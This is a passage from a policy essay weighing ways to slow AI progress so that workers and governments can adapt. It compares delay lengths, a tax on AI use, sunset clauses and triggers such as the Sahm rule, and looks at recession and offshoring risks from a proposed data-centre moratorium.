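| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 2 | 4 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | The same | 8–11 | 14–19 |
| 15% cap on capability research | About 1 year | An intelligence explosion | 27 | 46 |

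It would take nearly four years for even a tenth of these workers to leave, or just over two if retirements count. None of the designs would slow AI for close to that long.

The delays are rough estimates. They all come from one forecasting group, which expects AI to start automating its own development soon, and Lifland stresses that his medians have wide ranges. The comparison also favors the slowdown, because workers have little reason to leave until they believe their jobs are in danger.

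A year is more useful to institutions. The Cambridge residents' board took about half a year to decide on recombinant DNA, and the EU needed eight months to amend the AI Act. A legislature that started on the first day could probably hold a public deliberation, pass a wage insurance law and begin hiring the staff to run it. In five months it could do one of these things, and in four weeks it could do none of them.

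A pacing law could therefore give governments time to set up help for workers without giving the workers time to move. That makes it important to assign someone the duty of setting up the help, which neither Larsen and Dean's proposal nor Amodei's does.

### A tax on the use of AI

The Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes dealing with catastrophic risks by limiting computing power for research, and with mass unemployment by taxing the use of AI models above a set level of capability. How fast workers lose their jobs depends on how heavily employers use such models, so a government could raise the tax to slow the losses and lower it once people had adjusted.

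A tax on AI systems that replace workers addresses the cause of job loss more directly than a cap on research does, and it also raises money. But the tax has to be far higher to slow adoption than to raise revenue. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $20,000. A 10% tax brings in $2,000 a year, but the firm still saves $28,000 and replaces the clerk. To save the job, the tax would have to exceed 150%, and it would then bring in nothing. If the system's price fell to $10,000, the tax would have to exceed 400%.

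A modest tax can at most protect jobs that AI does only slightly more cheaply than people, and pay for help for everyone else. If retraining costs $10,000 per person, five years of the 10% tax on the system that replaced the clerk would cover the clerk's course, but somebody would have to lend the money at the start.

Firms could also avoid a tax on only capable models by switching to a model just below the threshold, and existing models can do much of the work in a call centre. A lower threshold would cover those models, but it would also tax a nurse who uses a chatbot to write up her notes.

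### What should end a slowdown

If a slowdown has a fixed end date, everybody knows how long it will last, but its opponents can just wait for it to end. In the Senate example, suppose the moratorium expires after one year and the industry's allies lose 2 during that year. They would rather wait and lose 2 than accept a law that makes them lose 4. An open-ended moratorium has the opposite problem, because its supporters lose nothing by stalling.

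A sunset clause could avoid both faults if it replaced the moratorium with something neither side much liked. For example, construction could resume after a year, but a tax on AI use would begin the same day and pay into a fund for displaced workers. If the tax made the industry's allies worse off by 5, waiting would now make them worse off by 7 in total, and they would rather agree on the law. Opponents of data centres could no longer keep the moratorium by blocking that law. The industry would lobby to cancel the tax, as companies persuaded the EU to postpone rules they were not ready for.

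A slowdown could end when a milestone is met, such as the completion of New York's environmental study. A milestone for adaptation would test the country's preparations instead of the model, so a law might let developers train the next generation of models only after a regulator had filled its posts and a wage insurance scheme had paid its first claims. The people responsible for meeting the milestone may have no reason to hurry. A government that wanted to stop AI could do so by not hiring anyone, and one that hired slowly would delay companies through its own inefficiency. A backstop date would limit the delay, and any extension should need a fresh vote.

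With an automatic trigger, legislators would not have to vote again each time conditions changed. Unemployment would be a poor trigger, because AI could raise it too gradually to set the trigger off. For example, the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed to trigger automatic payments in a recession, takes effect when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low over the previous 12 months. The United States has a workforce of about 170 million, so if AI put 500,000 more people out of work every year, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.3 points a year. After five years, 2.5 million people would be unemployed because of AI, and the rule would never have taken effect.

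The opposite error is as likely. An oil shock could raise unemployment by a full point and slow AI for no good reason.

A better trigger might be the waiting list for retraining. In Levy Yeyati's model, people give up and leave the workforce for good when job losses exceed the retraining places available. A tax on AI use could rise whenever the average wait exceeded six months and fall when it dropped below three. Companies could then bring the tax down by paying for more places, which would give them the same reason to help workers that the dock employers had. The law would have to count only courses that led to jobs, or companies would fund the cheapest course they could find.

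Each of these endings depends on money. A thousand extra officials at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, whereas retraining a million workers at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion. A legislature can pay for the officials from an ordinary budget, so a slowdown intended to strengthen regulators needs little more than a vote. A slowdown intended to help workers should come with its own source of revenue, which favors a tax on AI use over a cap on research that raises no money.

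### Lost benefits

If a slowdown delays all of AI's benefits by the same amount, there is a simple way to estimate the loss:

total loss = length of the delay × yearly benefit once AI is in full use

This holds however gradually the benefits build up, as long as they eventually level off. It doesn't account for people's preference for having money sooner. Suppose AI eventually adds $1 trillion a year to American incomes, or about 3%. A delay of two or three days would cost $5 billion to $8 billion, a five-month delay about $420 billion, and a year's delay $1 trillion.

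If ten million workers would each lose $10,000 a year to AI, a year's delay would save them $100 billion, a tenth of the $1 trillion it would cost the country. For the same $1 trillion, the government could give each of them $100,000. Unless AI's benefits are much smaller or its harm to workers much larger than this, the wages saved would not be enough to justify the cost of a year's delay. The delay would also have to lead to better laws, prevent a disaster, or give the public a say that people value for its own sake.

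A narrow measure gives up far fewer of AI's benefits than a broad one. For example, a tax on replacing customer service staff with AI wouldn't delay a cancer drug. The bill before Congress, which would place a moratorium on AI data centers, is about as broad as a measure can be. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that it would limit internet capacity and slow critical services (Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

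### The risk of a recession

On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, an interviewer asked Bernie Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much in a technology that their own leaders call dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). He granted that AI significantly affects the American economy but did not say that a recession would follow.

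The bill could itself disrupt the economy because it would take effect so suddenly. If data centres account for 2% of national spending and half of that goes on imports, stopping construction overnight would immediately cut demand for American goods and work by 1%. Laid-off builders would also spend less, reducing demand further. American chip companies would lose sales for new data centres at home, and perhaps for upgrades. The export ban would add to their losses by letting them sell AI chips only to countries with comparable laws.

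A recession would most hurt the people the bill is supposed to help. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%. A moratorium that saved some clerks' jobs from AI but pushed unemployment above 8% could easily leave displaced workers worse off overall.

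Sanders's reply is somewhat persuasive if the boom will end anyway. Tangermann quotes Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying that heavy investment in a new technology eventually levels off and contracts. The longer construction continues before that happens, the more there may be to lose. But this is a reason to slow construction gradually. Congress could let companies finish the sites they have started and limit only new ones. New York's order withholds permits but, unlike the federal bill, doesn't stop work that already has them.

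### Would the work move abroad?

If the United States alone stopped building, companies could put their data centres in Canada or the Gulf and sell American employers the same services from there. The clerks would still lose their jobs, and the construction work would go abroad too. The export ban is meant to prevent this. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* cites the ban in reply to the claim that such a moratorium would leave out export controls.

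The ban would work as long as other countries depended on American chips. It would also give every other government, including allies, a strong reason to buy chips from China or develop its own. After a few years, Congress might have less influence over AI abroad than it has now. Exempting countries that also agreed to slow down would reduce that risk, but the bill exempts only countries that pass laws comparable to American ones, which Congress has not yet written.

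A tax on use avoids part of the problem because it can be based on the customer's location. An insurance company in Ohio would owe the same tax whether its AI ran in Ohio or Ontario. The company could still move its whole claims department to Ontario, but that is harder than changing AI suppliers.

Limits on research could change who leads in AI. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American AI development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for a short slowdown, but followers that do their own research would still catch up. Lifland thinks making AI safe will require slowing it for many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably also require an international agreement.

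A slowdown meant to give people time to adapt would depend less on China's cooperation than one meant for safety. A dangerous Chinese model would endanger Americans wherever it ran. But a Chinese model would replace an American bookkeeper only if an American client used it, and Congress can tax or regulate that use without other countries' agreement. Congress can't stop an exporter in Shenzhen from cutting its costs with AI and underselling a factory in Ohio, so a slowdown would protect workers least in industries that compete with imports. Hospitals and local law firms have few foreign rivals, so a country could slow adoption there on its own for years.
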